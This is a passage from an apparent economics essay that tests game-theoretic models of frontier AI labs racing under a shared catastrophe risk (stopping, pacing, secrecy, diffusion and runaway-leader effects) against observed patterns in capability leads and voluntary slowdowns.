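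In the simplest version, the leader also has no reason to advance until its rival catches up. But OpenAI has often replaced its own leading model before a rival caught up. A version that allows larger gaps can fit this behavior, because the leader then gains by extending its lead.

This model fits the facts about leads and catch-up best so far. Its mechanism also resembles the one in the study of Intel and AMD, where learning from the leader kept laggards investing. However, the model includes no catastrophe and no choice about safety, so a firm in it can't be careless, publish a safety framework or pause because it is worried.

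### When each firm decides when to stop

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* adds a shared hazard to a race between two firms. Each firm's technology improves at the same constant speed until the firm stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but the risk disappears once both have stopped.

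A firm near its stopping point compares the percentage by which a little more development would raise its profits with the chance of disaster during that development. Suppose that a month of development initially raises profits by 5%, that this gain halves every two years, and that each month brings a 2% risk of disaster. The gain falls to 2% after about 32 months. If the gain doesn't depend on the rival's technology, both firms stop then. By then, the chance that a disaster has already happened is about 47%.

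The firms stop together because each immediately sees what the other does. At month 32, a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and also prefer to stop. If firms learn of each other's actions only after a long delay, both may keep racing forever because each expects the other to, and disaster is then certain. Faster detection limits how far they overshoot.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each thinks its rival is probably reckless and will never stop, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might race forever or stop at once. At that level of trust, better monitoring can initially make matters worse, because each firm becomes more willing to wait to see whether the other stops first.

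This model helps explain why executives say they would pause if everyone did. It explains little about the observed slowdowns, though, because frontier firms have only stopped temporarily. It also assumes away the first two stylized facts. Both firms start at the same point and move at the same speed, so neither leads until one gives up.

### When firms can slow down and speed up again

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lets each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible whenever the most capable system is above the threshold, so pausing doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up with that system.

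Profits depend on two numbers. Developing at full speed for a year raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant λ a year above the threshold and zero below it. Two cut-offs then determine what happens:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing at the threshold is not.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
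- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but a race at full speed isn't.

If α is 40%, β is 30% and safety research advances at half of full speed, the cut-offs are 5% and 20% a year. If safety research speeds up to three-quarters of full speed, they fall to 2.5% and 10%, so pacing becomes possible at lower risks.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed. The leader may race for a while, but if safety is not too far behind, it eventually pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. A leader can therefore slow down alone out of rational self-interest. Whether slowing down is more profitable than racing depends on what the rival will do later. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival draws level and then has to race anyway earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by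 racing throughout, so it does not slow down. If the rival would pace alongside it after drawing level, the leader would earn more by slowing down.

The record fits parts of this pattern. GPT-4 was ahead of every rival's model during its seven months of testing, and Anthropic led the ECI when it paused its riskier training in summer 2026. OpenAI was behind on the same index when it slowed down that July, and Anthropic was behind when it held back Mythos. But both had strong unreleased models at the time, so either may have been ahead internally. Rivals kept developing meanwhile, as followers do in the model.

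No leader has taken the next step in the pattern, which is to wait for a rival to draw level and then continue with it at a joint, safer pace. OpenAI ended its training pauses once it had made its systems more secure, and the best ECI score kept rising quickly. Brief pauses to fix problems during an ordinary race would look much the same.

### Why equal speeds can't produce a new leader

Catch-up is a more basic problem for this model. If the leader develops at speed a₁ and the follower at a₂, the gap between them changes at the rate a₁ − a₂. When both race at full speed, that rate is 1 − 1 = 0, so the gap never closes. The follower catches up only if the leader slows down, and in the pacing equilibrium it then stays level instead of overtaking. Fudenberg and Koh also describe an equilibrium in which firms take turns at risky development, which might pass the lead back and forth, but nobody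 has observed frontier firms holding back while a rival takes its turn.

Real lead changes must therefore come from something the model omits. Candidates include luck, copying, differences in compute, and release schedules, which could produce lead changes without anyone catching up.

Suppose two firms' in-house models both improve by 14 ECI points a year, the current pace at the frontier. Each firm releases its best model every three months, and the two firms' releases are six weeks apart. If the firms are level in-house, every release is 1.75 points better than the rival's last one, so the top score passes to the other firm every six weeks. It still does if one firm is a point ahead in-house. One firm keeps the top score only if its in-house lead is above 1.75 points.

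We chose this schedule to resemble the real one, so its short tenures are not evidence for it. It is also too regular. The lead passes to another firm with every release, but it did so in only 12 of the 20 steps between actual records. Still, the schedule shows that Fudenberg and Koh's model could fit the public record better if it separated what firms have developed from what they have released. Anthropic went from 5.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro to slightly ahead in 47 days. At the average pace, it would have gained less than 2 points. Anthropic had been holding back Mythos since February, so some of that jump was probably progress it had already made.

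### What firms can't see

In an extension of the model, a firm's capability stays hidden for a fixed time before it affects profits, risk or rivals' decisions. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can then build a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − g, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half, a four-month delay lets the firm build a lead of two months of full-speed progress before anyone notices.

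Pacing can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater, and above the upper cut-off it survives any delay. With the profit figures above, a discount rate of 20% and a risk of 10% a year, the firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 28 months. The limit falls to just over five months at a 6% risk and to less than three at 5.5%. OpenAI took almost four months to release o3 after announcing it, so hidden periods of a realistic length could make pacing unsustainable at the lowest of these risks.

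Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example by letting evaluators such as METR work inside them. Anthropic has begun to do so. This helps against rivals only if the rivals learn of the evaluators' findings and trust them.

Hidden progress has the opposite effect in the 1983 patent-race model, where it gives a follower a chance to catch up. As the information lag shrinks to zero, even the smallest lead makes the follower drop out. Secrecy may therefore help keep the frontier competitive while making it harder for the same firms to slow down together. Neither model can be used to judge which effect is larger, because the 1983 model has no shared danger and the 2026 model doesn't let firms drop out.

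### How much slower would a common rule be?

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race between three labs over a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under a common rule that sets every lab's research share to maximise their joint payoff.

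Only some of these figures are results, and many others are Gan's own assumptions or come from the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed AI scenarios.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period when labs race | 18 months | AI Futures Project scenario |
| Chance of catastrophe when labs race | 75% | AI Futures Project scenario |
| Compute for capability research when labs race | 50% | Imposed |
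| Compute for safety | 5% | Assumed |
| Commercial prize as a share of the labs' total value | 50% | Assumed |
| Increase in the odds of winning from a month's head start | About 8% | Fitted to give 50% research |
| Compute for capability research under a common rule | 0.06% | Result |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | Result |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | Result |

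The model assumes both a modest safety share and a large research share for a racing lab, so neither is evidence for it. It gives safety 5% of all compute and capability research 50%, which makes safety about 9% of research compute, higher than Anthropic's estimate of 6%.

The real contribution is an account of why labs race. Slowing down by a month reduces the cumulative hazard by some amount, V. A lab accepts the delay only if V is large enough, and its threshold is

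N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the total value. With three labs, discounting and the shared hazard contribute 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% a month, and competition for the prize contributes 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. A month's delay is therefore worthwhile for a racing lab only if it reduces the hazard by at least about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the required reduction is only 0.25%, because no lab can gain on another.

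Compute doubles every six months in the model, so even a research share of 0.06% isn't a complete stop. By month 69, 0.06% of the compute is more than three times as much as half of the initial stock. A lab can delay most of its research and then do it with far more chips and safety knowledge. Research also has diminishing returns to compute, so cutting the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff from only 18 to 22 months.

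The predictions are very sensitive to the number of labs. Two labs would use 11% of their compute for research, three would use 50%, and four would use the maximum of 95%. In June 2026 there were two, three or eight frontier firms, depending on the cut-off. Anyone using the model to forecast research shares would first have to decide which firms count, and the forecasts would then depend mostly on Gan's fitted prize competition.

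The effect of a common rule depends less on the exact level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the rule reduces it to about 4%. However, if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the racing labs choose 50% research, so the model would need a different calibration.

Gan also estimates that if one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Rivals initially don't respond to a slight cut. This is consistent with rivals apparently ignoring the pauses of 2026, which were short and partial, but the model can't explain the pauses themselves, because each lab in it picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period.

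### Would publishing everything slow labs down?

One of Gan's results is that all labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab published its capability findings immediately. This seems to conflict with what has happened.

This happens for two reasons. No lab could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer improve a lab's odds of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also advance every lab's systems and raise the whole shared hazard, so a lab could no longer ignore most of the danger its research creates.

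Open-weight models catch up quickly, which shows that ideas and models spread at the frontier, but the top ECI score has kept rising at about the same rate.

Real diffusion falls far short of what Gan assumes, so this doesn't refute the result. Findings take months to spread, the leading labs keep much of their research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. A lab can also publish a model's weights without publishing how to make the next one. At the fitted value of κ, a six-month delay alone would raise the publishing lab's odds against any one rival by more than half, so labs would still have a strong incentive to race.

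Partial diffusion may keep a race going. In step-by-step models, copying brings a laggard back into contention, and close rivals have a strong reason to innovate. Only complete and immediate publication removes the reward for being first. Between no diffusion and full, immediate publication, more openness could speed labs up or slow them down, and Gan's result covers only one of those extremes.

It also assumes that the prize keeps its value when every lab has the same technology. Firms selling identical models would probably have to cut their prices, which could lead them to invest less. That might also slow progress, but for a different reason than the one in the model. Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, which suggests that at least one large firm saw commercial value in secrecy.

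### Do short leads rule out a runaway leader?

Some theories predict that a lead in AI will grow, because better AI speeds up research or earns money that pays for more compute. RAND's idea of a decisive economic advantage is one of these theories. If such an effect had been strong from the start, GPT-4's long lead should have grown. Instead, OpenAI lost it, and no later lead has lasted nearly as long.

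Weaker or later versions survive. To see why, we need a model in which the leader's progress also helps its followers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the capability gap each month. If the gap is G, the leader's speed is v₁ and the follower's own research adds v₂, then

change in G per month = v₁ − v₂ − δG

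In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. The model is set to match both figures, which come from the AI Futures Project, so they don't test it. They imply that δ is about 0.106 and that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because there is less to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

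Applying the same δ to the ECI gives a rough idea of how these forces balance. The frontier advances by about 1.17 points a month. If the gap held steady at 8 points, diffusion would supply 0.106 × 8 = 0.85 points a month, or 73% of the follower's progress. Even a follower that did no research of its own would settle 9.4 months behind, because the gap would stop growing once diffusion alone moved the follower as fast as the leader.

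If being ahead speeds up the leader by k points a month for every point of its lead, the gap grows without limit when k is greater than δ and settles down when k is smaller. For the gap to grow without limit, an 8-point lead would have to add more than 0.85 points a month to the leader's speed, which is most of the current pace. The steady gaps since 2024 suggest that k has been below δ, but it may still be above zero, and it could rise as AI does more of the research.

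METR's rough finding that Anthropic's internal models double the pace of its AI progress doesn't settle this either, because k depends on how much more help the leader gets from its models than a rival gets from models a few months older. That difference has probably been small so far. A firm could increase it by keeping its best research system to itself, which would also reduce δ.

Even with diffusion, the capability gap between leader and follower can grow while the lag in months stays short. When Gan's equations are solved for a leader that never slows down, the gap grows about elevenfold during the 18-month takeoff, from 0.06 to 0.65 on a scale where the whole takeoff is 1, while the lag shrinks from six months to about five.

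Short leads contradict theories in which an early advantage compounds from the beginning, but they are consistent with theories in which compounding starts at some later capability level or only when the best systems stay secret.

### How each model does on the six facts

In the table, the stopping and pacing models are Fudenberg and Koh's, and the takeoff and follower models are Gan's.

| Model | Short leads | Fast catch-up | Few frontier firms | Modest safety spending | Voluntary frameworks | Occasional slowdowns |
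|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent race with exit | Reproduces while both firms compete | Reproduces if luck or secrecy helps followers | Contradicts if laggards must quit, since one firm remains | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Harris and Vickers' uncertain race | Contradicts unless luck keeps closing gaps | Reproduces only through luck | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Step-by-step innovation | Reproduces | Reproduces if followers innovate or imitate quickly | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
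| Stopping model | Silent: firms start level | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent: stops are permanent |
| Pacing model | Silent when both race: the initial gap persists | Contradicts unless the leader slows | Silent | Silent: safety advances by itself | Silent | Reproduces in the pacing equilibrium |
| Takeoff model | Silent: all labs finish together | Silent | Silent | Silent: set at 5% | Silent on adoption, reproduces weak promises | Silent: research shares never change |
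| Follower model | Silent: the initial lag is an input | Silent: fitted to a catch-up target | Silent | Silent: set at 5% | Silent | Silent: pauses are imposed |
| Runaway leader | Contradicts if compounding starts early, otherwise silent | Contradicts if compounding starts early, otherwise silent | Contradicts if compounding starts early, otherwise silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The takeoff model's implication for frameworks depends on its result that labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to slow down, because each would gain by speeding up again. The pacing model's implication for catch-up applies to in-house capability. Staggered releases could explain some of the changes in the public rankings, but probably not how Google and Anthropic recovered from being more than nine months behind GPT-4.
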